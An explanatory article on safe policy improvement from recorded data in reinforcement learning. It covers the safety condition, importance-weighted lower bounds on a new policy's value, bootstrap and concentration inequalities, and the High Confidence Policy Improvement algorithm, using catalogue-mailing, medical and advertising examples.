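# Safe policy improvement from recorded data: high-confidence, percentile and baseline-bootstrapping guarantees

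## The problem of replacing a working policy using only recorded data

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and their rewards. An organisation already uses a rule for some repeated decision, such as which dose to give or which advertisement to show, and has recorded what the rule did and what happened next. It wants to compute a better rule from that record alone, and it will switch only if the new rule beats the old one with a stated probability. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, motivates the problem with the example of a disease that is sometimes fatal. Doctors already have a treatment, and past cases may point to a better one, but nobody should adopt it without good evidence.

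In *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2006) worked with a mail-order company that sold women's clothing and had records on about 1.73 million customers, including every mailing from 1996 to 2002. Every two or three weeks, the company chose who would get the next catalogue, based mainly on who was likely to order from it. The researchers computed a mailing policy that also counted later purchases and then tested it, which is rare in this literature. The test covered 60,000 customers over six months and 12 mailings, with some customers kept on the old policy as a control group.

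Under the new policy, total profit, including an estimate of future profit at the end of the test, rose by 7% for low-value customers and 10% for moderate-value customers, roughly in line with the model's predictions of 11% and 5%. For the most valuable third, it fell by 16%, although the model had predicted a 3% gain. The new policy mailed these customers less often. But the firm had previously mailed them more than 85% of the time, so the recorded data had few examples of not mailing them, and nearly all of those came from nine of the 108 mailing dates. After the test, the firm wanted to use the new policy for its less valuable customers and kept the old one for the best. This division was sensible, but the firm found it only after losing profit on its best customers. Safe policy improvement tries to find such a division before a test.

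### States, actions and value

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the catalogue study, a state was a group of customers with similar histories (500 groups of active customers, built from 13 variables), the actions were "mail" and "do not mail", and the reward was the profit on any order minus the cost of mailing.

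A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its value in a model M is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

ρ(π, M) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The true model, M\*, is unknown. The organisation has only batch data D, a fixed list of states, actions, rewards and next states, and cannot collect more before deciding. The behaviour policy is the one that generated the data, and the baseline, π_b, is the policy now in use, which a new one must beat. The two are often the same, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines the problem with a single policy in both roles. They differ when an organisation has changed its policy over the recorded years, as the catalogue firm had done repeatedly.

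Methods also differ in what they need to know about the baseline policy. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, assume access to the baseline's action probabilities, while some earlier methods need only its value. A hospital may have recorded neither, though *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one can estimate the baseline from the data.

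### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

The obvious approach is to estimate a model from the recorded data and find the best policy in that model. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the record shows action a in state s. The share of those occasions that led to s′ estimates P(s′ | s, a), and the average reward estimates the true mean reward. These estimates form a model M̂, in which standard algorithms can find the policy with the highest value. Laroche and colleagues call this "Basic RL". With unlimited data on every action in every state, it would find the best policy. With limited data, it tends to choose a policy whose value M̂ overestimates.

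Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) show in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* why an action chosen for its high estimated value tends to look better than it is. Their example has one state and two actions, both with a true average reward of zero. Someone estimates each average from n observations and picks the action with the higher estimate. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is above zero on average, by about 0.56/√n if single rewards have variance 1.

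The problem is worse when some actions have much less data than others. Suppose the usual action is worth 1.00 and the data determine this value almost exactly, while an alternative is worth 0.80 but has been tried so few times that its estimate has a standard error of 0.5. With normally distributed errors, the alternative looks better about 34% of the time. With ten such alternatives and independent errors, at least one looks better than the usual action in about 98% of datasets, and the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.57. Choosing the action with the highest estimate favors actions whose values are overestimated, and rarely tried actions tend to have the largest errors. In a sequential problem, an overestimate in one state also raises the estimated value of every state that leads to it.

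The effect is large in real data. Using the catalogue records and a simpler set of 64 states, Mannor and colleagues computed a policy from 1% of the data, still about 1.6 million observations, and compared its estimated value on that sample with its estimated value on the other 99%. The estimate from the 1% sample was too high by about 6.3% of the best achievable value, or roughly $2, when the largest possible gain over the firm's own policy was about $5.

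Simester and colleagues found something more awkward. At a monthly interest rate of 3%, the policy they computed from 1.63 million customers had an estimated value of $74.14 per customer, and the policy from a subsample of 100,000 had $78.31. On customers whom they had kept out of both calculations, the corrected figures were $71.16 and $67.76. So the smaller record gave the more attractive estimate and the worse policy. (Short of time, they took the policy from the smaller sample into the field test.)

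Held-out data can correct the estimate of a policy's value, and later methods rely heavily on this, but they don't improve the policy itself. They also can't fill gaps in the record. The firm chose which held-out customers to mail in the same way as for everyone else, so the held-out data also contain few examples of valuable customers whom the firm didn't mail.

### The safety condition

What the organisation wants can be put in one line. A method that computes a new policy π_new from the data is safe if

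Pr( ρ(π_new, M\*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M\*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The failure probability δ is the largest accepted chance that the new policy falls short, so δ = 0.05 means a risk of at most one in twenty. The slack ζ is the amount by which the new policy may fall below the baseline and still count as safe. If the baseline is worth $55 per customer and ζ is $1, a policy worth $54 passes, so a "safe improvement" can be worse than the baseline when ζ is positive. The guarantee allows slack because precise estimates need a lot of data. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving ζ takes about four times as much data.

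Some methods use a fixed number instead of the baseline's value. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, the user chooses a performance level, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy whose performance is below that level is at most δ.

A method may also return nothing, in which case the baseline stays. Thomas defines the output as either a policy or the message "No Solution Found". This option is necessary because some datasets support no change. However, a method that never proposes a change always satisfies the safety condition but is useless, so a fair test measures how often a method finds a real improvement while keeping to its δ. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), whose method falls back on the baseline wherever it declines to choose, reports both the improvement rate and the error rate. In more than 2,000 repetitions on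 synthetic data, the error rate was at or below 0.05.

The condition limits how often a method returns a bad policy. As Thomas points out, this does not mean that a returned policy is good with probability 1 − δ. Imagine 1,000 possible datasets and a method that returns nothing on 950 of them and a harmful policy on the other 50. At δ = 0.05 the method meets the condition, even though every policy it returns is harmful. A reasonable method will not behave like this, but the condition alone does not rule it out.

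Much of the theory pursues a more ambitious aim than beating the baseline. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, under which a policy is within a small distance of the best possible one, again with probability 1 − δ. These can require enormous amounts of data. Thomas cites an algorithm that would need about 10¹⁷ time steps to guarantee a near-optimal policy on a small grid puzzle, where his own methods find a high-confidence improvement after about 10³. The comparison is a little unfair, because the larger figure comes from a theoretical bound and the smaller one from experiments, but the gap is fourteen orders of magnitude, so guaranteeing near-optimality probably still takes far more data.

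### What the probability ranges over

The condition contains a probability, so something in it must be random. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) compare the two candidates.

In the frequentist reading, the true model is fixed and the dataset is random. If the catalogue firm could repeat the years 1996 to 2002 a thousand times, with the same kinds of customers and the same mailing rules but different luck, each run would yield a different dataset, and the method would compute a policy from each. At δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0, it may return a policy worse than the baseline in up to about 50 of the runs. Since nobody knows the true model, the guarantee has to hold for every model the assumptions allow. Thomas defines safety this way.

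The Bayesian reading treats the firm's dataset as fixed and the model as random. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible models before seeing the data, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. The condition is then that models in which the new policy is good enough have at least 95% of the posterior probability in total. Laroche and colleagues write the condition in this form. It gives a clinic a guarantee based on the data it has, which is what it wants when choosing a policy, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the prior.

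Both statements use the same symbols and often the same value, 0.95, but a method can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

### Other things that "safe" can mean

Laroche and colleagues call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning. Here it means only protection against misjudging a policy's average value because data are limited. Mannor and colleagues distinguish this error from the randomness in outcomes that remains even when the model is known exactly. That randomness averages out for a firm with a million customers, but not for an individual patient. A treatment policy can have a higher average value than the old one, and pass every test in this literature, while seriously harming a few people.

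Keeping a system out of harmful states is therefore a separate task. One approach is shielding, which blocks actions that carry too high a risk of reaching such a state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines shielding with safe policy improvement. Safe exploration is a different problem because it concerns a system that is still learning by trying actions in a dangerous setting, whereas here no new policy is tried until the calculation is finished. A guarantee about value also covers only what the reward measures. If a hospital's reward includes survival but not pain, a new policy could cause more pain and still meet the guarantee.

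### What all the methods assume

The guarantees assume that the environment has not changed since the data were recorded. Thomas gives the example of bacteria that became resistant to a drug after a hospital collected its data. The old records then make the drug look better than it now is. The same problem arises with a robot whose joints have worn since the recording. Any method that learns from past data needs some assumption of this kind, and δ does not include the risk that the assumption is false.

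The recorded states must also hold enough information to predict what follows. A reviewer of the catalogue study worried that customers who began to get fewer catalogues would change their expectations, and therefore their buying, in ways that the 13 variables did not capture. Simester and colleagues conceded the point. Methods depend on this assumption to different degrees. Thomas derives his bounds for processes in which the record shows only part of the state, because real problems seldom fit the Markov model, but he still requires that the behaviour policy chose its actions from what the record shows. Doctors break that requirement when they act on a patient's appearance without recording it.

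Finally, the data must cover the actions that the new policy would take. Coverage can vary greatly within one dataset. The catalogue firm mailed 59% of its customers in an average period, but 93% of some valuable groups and as few as 9% of some less valuable ones. Steier describes coverage as the binding constraint once the dataset is fixed. If the behaviour policy never visited the situations that a new policy would lead to, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions, and more data from the same policy will not help. This assumption failed for the firm's best customers, and the methods differ most in how they handle partial coverage.

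Methods for safe policy improvement fall into three main families. The first computes a lower bound on the new policy's value, using importance weights that compare how probable the recorded actions are under the new policy and under the behaviour policy. The second applies the percentile criterion to a Bayesian posterior over models. For each policy, it finds the highest value that the policy reaches or exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest. The third, baseline bootstrapping, copies the baseline policy's action probabilities wherever there are too few observations and optimizes only the remaining probabilities.

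## Lower bounds on a new policy's value from recorded trajectories

High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses trajectories recorded under one policy to compute a lower bound on the value of another. A trajectory is one complete run of decisions, such as one patient's course of treatment. The bound must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, so an organisation can compare it with its baseline's value before using the new policy. The calculation takes the new policy as given, and searching for one in the same data raises a further problem.

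### The importance-weighted return

Take a trajectory τ with T steps. Its return R(τ) is the discounted sum of its rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write β for the behaviour policy and π for the new policy. The probability of τ under either policy is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities for each state and reward. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio:

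w(τ) = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | β) = [π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / β(a_T | s_T)]

This ratio is the importance weight. Computing it takes only the two policies' action probabilities and no knowledge of how the environment works. The importance-weighted return is X = w(τ)R(τ), and its average over trajectories from β is

E[X] = Σ Pr(τ | β) × [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | β)] × R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | π) R(τ) = ρ(π)

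where the sums run over all possible trajectories. So X is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value.

Suppose a clinic gives drug A to 80% of its patients and drug B to the other 20%. Drug A cures 50% of the patients who take it, and drug B cures 70%. A new policy would give each drug to half the patients. Each patient on A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each patient on B gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted cure rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.7 = 0.6, which is the cure rate the new policy would achieve.

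The two sums match only if β sometimes takes every action that π might take. If the clinic had never used drug B, the terms for B would be missing. But returns are never negative, so missing terms can only make the estimate too low on average. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) points out that a lower bound on this smaller average is still a lower bound on the policy's value. With this estimate, a gap in coverage can lead an organisation to reject a good policy, but it doesn't raise the risk of accepting a bad one.

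### How the weights grow with the horizon

If the recorded action is twice as likely under the new policy at each of 10 steps, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and with 20 such steps it is over a million.

*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) gives a small example. The behaviour policy picks each of two actions with probability 1/2. The new policy always takes the first action, and the only reward, 1, comes after taking that action H times in a row, so the new policy is worth 1. Under the behaviour policy, a trajectory earns the reward with probability 1/2^H and then has a weight of 2^H, while every other trajectory has a weighted return of 0. The average weighted return over n trajectories has variance (2^H − 1)/n.

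With 10 steps and 1,000 trajectories, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 1, as large as the value being estimated. There is a 38% chance that no recorded trajectory earns the reward, in which case the estimate is 0. Each added step doubles the number of trajectories needed for the same precision, so data needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. This example is worse than is typical. If the new policy differs from the old one at only a few steps, the ratios at the other steps are 1 and the weights stay moderate.

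The standard way to turn an average into a bound makes matters worse. For n independent values between 0 and b with average X̄, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π) ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Here b is the largest possible weighted return, whether or not it ever occurs. At δ = 0.05, reducing the subtracted term to 0.1 takes 150 trajectories when b = 1 and about 157 million when b = 1,024. Each doubling of b quadruples the number of trajectories needed.

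### Truncating the large values

In practice, most of the range up to b is empty. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, limited here to 20 steps. No action was more than about three times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, but over 20 steps this allows a weighted return of more than a billion. Among 100,000 trajectories, the largest weighted return was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

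Their bound cuts off the large values. It replaces each Xᵢ by Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c), where c is a threshold. Lowering some of the values can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on ρ(π). To get one, they apply an existing inequality, the empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil, which uses the sample variance as well as the range. With a single threshold for all trajectories, the result is

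ρ(π) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n )

where Ȳ and V are the sample mean and sample variance of the truncated values. The range b has disappeared. Its replacement c is far smaller, and the term that contains c shrinks as 1/n, much faster than Hoeffding's 1/√n.

A high threshold c makes the second term large, and a low one reduces the mean too much. In mountain car, the best value was around 100, where the second term is only about 0.009. The proof requires a threshold that does not depend on the data used to compute the bound, because trying many thresholds and keeping the highest bound would favor those that did well by chance. Thomas and colleagues therefore use 1/20 of the trajectories to choose c and the other 19/20 to compute the bound.

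These are the 95% lower bounds that four inequalities gave on the mountain car data:

| Inequality | What limits it | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | Threshold c and sample variance | 0.154 |
| Anderson | Largest value in the sample | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein, untruncated | Largest possible value and sample variance | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value | −5,831,000 |

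The last two bounds are useless because the value cannot be below 0. Anderson's inequality uses the whole sample distribution and also does not depend on the largest possible value, but unlike the truncated bound, it requires all the trajectories to come from the same behaviour policy.

The truncated bound fails with probability at most δ at every sample size and for any distribution of weighted returns, provided that the trajectories are independent, the action probabilities are known and the environment doesn't change. A bound this general needs a lot of data. In a simulator of online advertising that Adobe built from a large company's records, the old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per trajectory of 20 decisions and the new one 0.086. It took 2 million trajectories for the 95% lower bound on the new policy's value to exceed the old policy's value. The company's website had several hundred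 thousand visitors a day, so it could probably collect that many trajectories in a week or two, but few hospitals could ever do so.

### Two approximate bounds and the gamma test

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues add two bounds that need less data but rest on an approximation. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed and gives

ρ(π) ≥ X̄ − t σ / √n

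where σ is the sample standard deviation and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and large n. By the central limit theorem, the normal approximation improves as n grows, but with strongly skewed data this can take a very large n.

The other bound uses a form of the bootstrap called BCa, for "bias-corrected and accelerated". The method draws n values at random from the recorded Xᵢ, with replacement, takes their mean, and repeats this 2,000 times. The simplest bootstrap would use the 5th percentile of those means as a 95% lower bound. BCa adjusts that percentile slightly with two corrections. One depends on how many of the resampled means fall below the original mean, and the other on the skewness of the data, estimated by leaving out one value at a time.

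Neither bound guarantees a failure probability of at most δ at a given sample size. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use either one "semi-safe". They defend this by arguing that the false assumption about the average may matter less than the assumption, common to all these methods, that the model of the environment is right.

To measure how often each bound fails, they computed 95% lower bounds on the mean of a gamma distribution with a true mean of 100 and a long upper tail, using between 20 and 2,000 samples and 100,000 trials. The truncated bound never exceeded the true mean, although a 95% bound would be allowed to fail in 5,000 trials. BCa failed about 5% of the time at all sample sizes. The t-test failed less than 5% of the time with few samples, because a few large values that raise the sample mean also raise the standard deviation, so the bound subtracts more. Its failure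 rate approached 5% as the number of samples grew. Thomas later repeated the test with a million trials and as few as 5 samples, and found that BCa's error rate was somewhat above 5%.

So the exact bound is very conservative, and BCa comes close to its nominal rate. But this gamma distribution is an easy test. Its skewness is about 1.4, while the weighted returns in Guo and colleagues' example have a skewness of about 32 at 10 steps. Resampling cannot produce a value absent from the data, so the bootstrap cannot account for rare trajectories with huge weights if they are missing. Missing large values usually make a lower bound too low, which is safe but unhelpful. The test is decent evidence for BCa when the policies are similar or the horizon is short, and weak evidence otherwise.

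### Shortening the product of weights

Later researchers have looked for estimates with less variance and for inequalities that waste less of the data, but *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes high-confidence evaluation as relatively underdeveloped.

Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward separately. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so the reward at step t needs only the ratios up to step t. The method is unbiased, needs no new assumption and works with the exact bound. In a digital-marketing problem, Thomas combined a version of it with the truncated inequality and 100,000 trajectories. The 95% lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%, above the old policy's observed 0.432%. But per-decision weights don't help in Guo and colleagues' example, because the only reward comes at the end.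 Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that these weights don't always reduce the variance in other problems either.

Guo and colleagues consider policies that choose among plans lasting several steps. If the old and new policies carry out each plan identically and differ only in how often they choose it, a horizon of H steps with plans of at least J steps has at most H/J ratios that can differ from 1. The worst-case variance then grows as 2^(H/J) instead of 2^H. For example, a clinic that sets doses weekly has four such ratios over 28 days instead of 28. This works only if the recorded decisions were made that way.

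Bounds based on state-visitation ratios go further by using the Markov property, under which how a trajectory reached its present state doesn't affect what comes next. They replace the product of past ratios with a single number, the frequency with which π reaches the state divided by the frequency with which β does. If actions affect rewards but not the next state, this number is 1. When each of the first 20 actions is twice as likely under π as under β, the weight at step 20 is then 2 instead of about a million.

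Liu and colleagues give conditions under which the variance grows only polynomially with the horizon, while that of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially. They also show that an improvement is not guaranteed over a finite horizon. In Guo and colleagues' example there is no improvement, because the behaviour policy reaches the last state in only one of every 2^(H−1) trajectories.

The visitation ratio is also unknown and has to be estimated, usually by fitting a function. A finite-sample bound must account for the error in this estimate, which requires assuming that the fitted function can come close to the true ratio. This assumption cannot be verified from the data alone. Using the visitation ratio to shorten the product therefore requires both this assumption and the Markov property, while per-decision weights need neither.

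### Accepting bias, or adding a model

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The result always lies between 0 and 1 and usually varies much less than the ordinary average, but it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which on average equals the *old* policy's value. The bias disappears as data accumulate, though sometimes slowly. In Guo and colleagues' example, the estimate is 0 until a recorded trajectory earns the reward (by their convention for a sum of zero weights), and 1 from then on. With 10 steps and 1,000 trajectories, it equals the correct value of 1 in 62% of datasets and 0 in the rest. The number of trajectories needed still grows as 2^H.

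A bias towards the old policy's value is a problem in a safety test. Thomas recommends combining BCa with a weighted, per-decision estimate when an approximate bound is acceptable. But he warns that if the new policy is worse than the best behaviour policy, which is the case the test should catch, the result may be a lower bound on the behaviour policy's value instead.

A more accurate estimate can also have less reliable confidence intervals. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) proposes a variant of the weighted estimate and reports that, as conditions get harder, the coverage of the variant's bootstrap intervals falls faster than its accuracy. The intervals are built around a biased estimate, so a narrow interval can miss the true value.

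Doubly robust estimates reduce variance with a prediction q̂(s, a) of the reward. For a single decision, the estimate from one record is

Σₐ π(a | s) q̂(s, a) + w × (r − q̂(s, aᵣ))

where the sum runs over all actions and aᵣ is the recorded one. The weight now multiplies only the prediction error. If the reward is 0.6 and the prediction was 0.5, a weight of 1,024 multiplies 0.1 instead of 0.6. When the behaviour policy's probabilities are correct, the estimate is right on average even with bad predictions, provided the predictions come from separate data. When the predictions are correct, it is right even with wrong probabilities, hence the name. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions and report mean squared errors that are often orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier methods.

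A doubly robust estimate can have a small average error without providing a lower bound on the new policy's value. Its weighted prediction error can be large and negative, so cutting off high values no longer limits the range, and the exact truncated bound does not apply directly. Analysts usually put a normal or bootstrap interval around the estimate, but these intervals are valid only in the limit of large samples.

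### Tighter inequalities for single decisions

Several of the best recent bounds are for contextual bandits, in which each record holds one decision, such as which advertisement to show a visitor. Each weight is therefore a single ratio instead of a product of ratios, though it can still be large.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a lower bound from the weighted estimate, which they call self-normalized. With v̂ as that estimate, the new policy's value is, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x) for x ≥ 2, at least

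B (v̂ − ε) − √( x / (2n) )

Negative quantities are set to 0. B is at most 1 and corrects for the bias, and ε measures how much the estimate varies. Redrawing the recorded visitors' actions from the known behaviour policy and tracking how the weights change gives both values. If the two policies are very different, a few records have most of the weight. For example, when 10 of 1,000 records have a weight of 100 and the others have 0, the effective sample size is 10.

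This bound holds at finite sample size, so the bias of the weighted estimate does not invalidate the guarantee. But it requires exactly one action in each context to earn a reward of 1 and all others to earn 0. Classification tasks meet this condition, but advertising often does not, since many visitors would not click on any ad.

Another method, empirical likelihood, starts with all probability distributions over the possible records and keeps those that fit the data well and make the weights average 1, as they must. The bound is the lowest policy value among them. In the experiments of *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (2019), the interval was much tighter than one based on the binomial distribution, and it avoided the persistent undercoverage of the normal interval. But the cut-off for a good fit comes from a chi-squared approximation, as *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit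 Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) also notes, so the guarantee is asymptotic.

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, get a tight bound that holds at finite sample size. They shrink each weighted reward with a logarithm instead of cutting it off. Written for rewards, a slightly simplified form of their bound is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

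ρ(π) ≥ (1/n) Σ (1/λ) ln(1 + λXᵢ) − ln(1/δ) / (λn)

With λ = 0.01, a weighted reward of 1 counts as 0.995, almost unchanged, while one of 1,024 counts as 242.

To prove the bound, consider the product of the factors 1 + λXᵢ. The factors are independent, so the product has mean (1 + λρ(π))ⁿ. A nonnegative quantity is at least 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 + λρ(π)) ≤ λρ(π) gives the bound. One has to fix λ before looking at the data, and Sakhi and colleagues use 1/√n in their comparisons.

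Sakhi and colleagues prove that their bound is tighter than the corresponding bounds for truncated weights and for "implicit exploration", which adds a constant to the behaviour policy's probability in the denominator. On one dataset with 16,384 records, their lower bound reached 96.5% of the policy's true value. Of the older methods, an empirical Bernstein bound with truncated weights reached 86%, and Kuzborskij and colleagues' bound reached 74%. With only 256 records, the figures were 64%, 8% and 0%, in the same order. Sakhi and colleagues again found their bound the tightest in about 500 scenarios drawn from 11 datasets.

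The main extra condition is that rewards are never negative, which excludes doubly robust estimates. The argument would also work for whole trajectories if each trajectory counted as one record, but the weighted returns would again contain long products of ratios. Sakhi and colleagues leave sequential problems to later work. Their original guarantee for learning a policy covers only one batch of data, and *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends the method to batches that arrive one after another.

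### Adding synthetic trajectories

When there are few recorded trajectories, another option is to fit a model to them and generate more. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows that simply adding the generated trajectories to the real ones is dangerous, because the estimate can look precise and still be wrong. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, importance sampling on the combined data gave a 95% interval only 0.008 wide, which did not contain the new policy's true value of −0.56.

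DR-PPI uses real data to correct a value estimate based on synthetic data. It starts with the average return of synthetic trajectories that a fitted model generates under the new policy. For each real trajectory, it takes the importance-weighted return and subtracts the average return of synthetic trajectories from the same starting state. The average of these differences estimates the model's bias, and adding it to the synthetic average removes that bias. To avoid correcting the model with the data it was fitted to, the method fits the model on one half of the real data and computes the correction on the other, then swaps the halves. The analysis assumes bounded weights and a known behaviour policy. The confidence interval relies on a normal approximation, so its guarantee is asymptotic.

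Synthetic data narrowed the interval in the sepsis simulator, where the DR-PPI interval was 1.19 wide, against 1.48 for a bootstrap interval from the real data alone. Even so, the DR-PPI interval's width was about twice the policy's value. In three other problems, the DR-PPI interval was about as wide as the intervals without synthetic data, or slightly wider than the best of them. This is unsurprising because the correction still contains the importance weights and their variance.

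A second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for the policy's value from one starting state, such as a given stage of a disease. It pools trajectories with similar starting states and similar returns, and assumes that policies, transitions and weights change smoothly. For finite samples, its theorem guarantees coverage of 1 − δ minus an error term that depends on the pooling. But this coverage is for the difference between the real and synthetic returns of a *single* new pair of trajectories, whereas the policy's value depends on the average difference. Covering a single difference with high probability does not in general guarantee covering the average, though Mandyam and colleagues argue that it is enough because a value is itself an average. For example, if 99 of 100 differences are 0 and the other is −1,000, an interval containing only 0 covers 99% of them but misses the average, which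 is −10. In repeated tests, the CP-Gen intervals contained the true value in 92% to 98% of runs, so this mismatch did little harm there, but there were only 25 or 50 runs per problem.

They also tested what happens when the behaviour policy's probabilities are slightly wrong, which matters for almost every bound based on importance weights. In an inventory problem with 11 equally likely actions, each with a true probability of about 0.09, they raised five of the probabilities by 0.02 in the calculation and lowered five by the same amount. Coverage at a nominal 95% fell from 98% to 84% for CP-Gen and from 96% to 82% for DR-PPI. A hospital that has to estimate its doctors' past policy from records could easily make errors of that size.

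## Choosing a candidate policy and testing it on held-out data

A lower bound with confidence 1 − δ is valid for one policy, chosen without looking at the data used to compute the bound. But finding a better policy may involve evaluating thousands of them.

### Why testing many policies inflates the error rate

Suppose an analyst tests two policies on the same data, each at δ = 0.05, and will adopt either one if it passes. If both policies are worse than the baseline, each test can wrongly pass its policy with probability up to 0.05, and the analyst makes a mistake if either test does. Thomas and colleagues point out that the probability of a mistake can therefore be as high as 2δ, or 0.1. It reaches 2δ if each test errs with probability δ and the two never err on the same dataset.

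If 20 bad policies were tested and their errors were independent, at least one would pass in 64% of datasets. With 100 bad policies, at least one would pass in more than 99%. In practice the errors are correlated, because every estimate uses the same trajectories. But choosing the policy with the highest bound still favors overestimates, just as choosing the one with the highest estimated value does.

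Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, simulated a case in which every change is for the worse. A treatment lowers the average outcome, whatever a person's score on some scale, and the baseline treats nobody. Adopting the policy with the highest estimated gain, with no safety test, made things worse in more than 80% of the simulated datasets. (The paper gives the sample size as 2,000 in one place and 12,000 in another.)

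### High Confidence Policy Improvement

The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* avoids this problem by putting one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. It chooses a single candidate policy using only the training set, then uses the test set once to compute a lower bound on that candidate's value.

Because the test trajectories played no part in choosing the candidate, the candidate is a fixed policy for any given training set, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. This holds for every training set, so it also holds overall. The search can therefore compare any number of policies without pushing the error rate above δ. A bad search can only produce a candidate that fails the test, which is one reason to give most of the data to the test.

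Any reinforcement learning method could supply the candidate, but a method that ignores the test may choose a policy with a high estimated value and little chance of passing. Thomas and colleagues therefore search for the policy with the highest score f(π), defined as follows:

- If the predicted lower bound reaches the required value, f(π) is the policy's estimated value.
- Otherwise, f(π) is the predicted lower bound.

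The prediction uses the mean and standard deviation of the weighted returns in the training set, but the number of trajectories in the test set. Suppose there are 200 trajectories for the search and 800 for the test, and the required value is 0.50. Policy A has an average weighted return of 0.60 on the training set, with a standard deviation of 1. A t-test bound from 200 trajectories would be 0.60 − 1.65/√200 = 0.48, which is below the required value. With 800 trajectories, the predicted bound is 0.60 − 1.65/√800 = 0.54, so A should pass, and its score is about 0.60. Policy B has a higher average, 0.70, but it departs further from the recorded policy, and its standard deviation is 4. Its predicted bound, 0.47, is below 0.50 and is also its score, so the search ranks A higher.

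With few training trajectories, the search tends to overfit. It finds a policy that looks excellent on those trajectories and then fails the test. To limit this, the algorithm can restrict the search to mixtures of the initial policy π_b and a new policy π:

μ(a | s) = α π(a | s) + (1 − α) π_b(a | s)

If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Mixing also limits the importance weights. When the data come from the initial policy, the largest possible ratio for this action is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, compared with 2.5 without mixing. Over ten such steps, the largest possible weight is about 270 instead of about 9,500.

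A small α prevents overfitting but also rules out large improvements, so the algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts, optimizes a mixture on all parts but one, and computes the score f on the part left out. It repeats this for every part and for different values of α, then uses the α with the highest average score to optimize the mixture on the whole training set.

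The algorithm then uses the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the required value, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found" and the initial policy stays in place. The analyst cannot then try the second-best candidate on the same test set at the same δ, because running two tests can raise the overall chance of accepting a policy that falls short of the required value above δ.

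Thomas and colleagues tried the algorithm on mountain car, with δ = 0.05 and an estimate of the initial policy's value as the required value. They ran 100 trials at each of four sample sizes. With 50 trajectories, the exact truncated bound never led to a change of policy. It first gave improvements at 900 trajectories, or at 400 with cross-validation. The two approximate bounds needed fewer, and the BCa bootstrap needed the fewest. At 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

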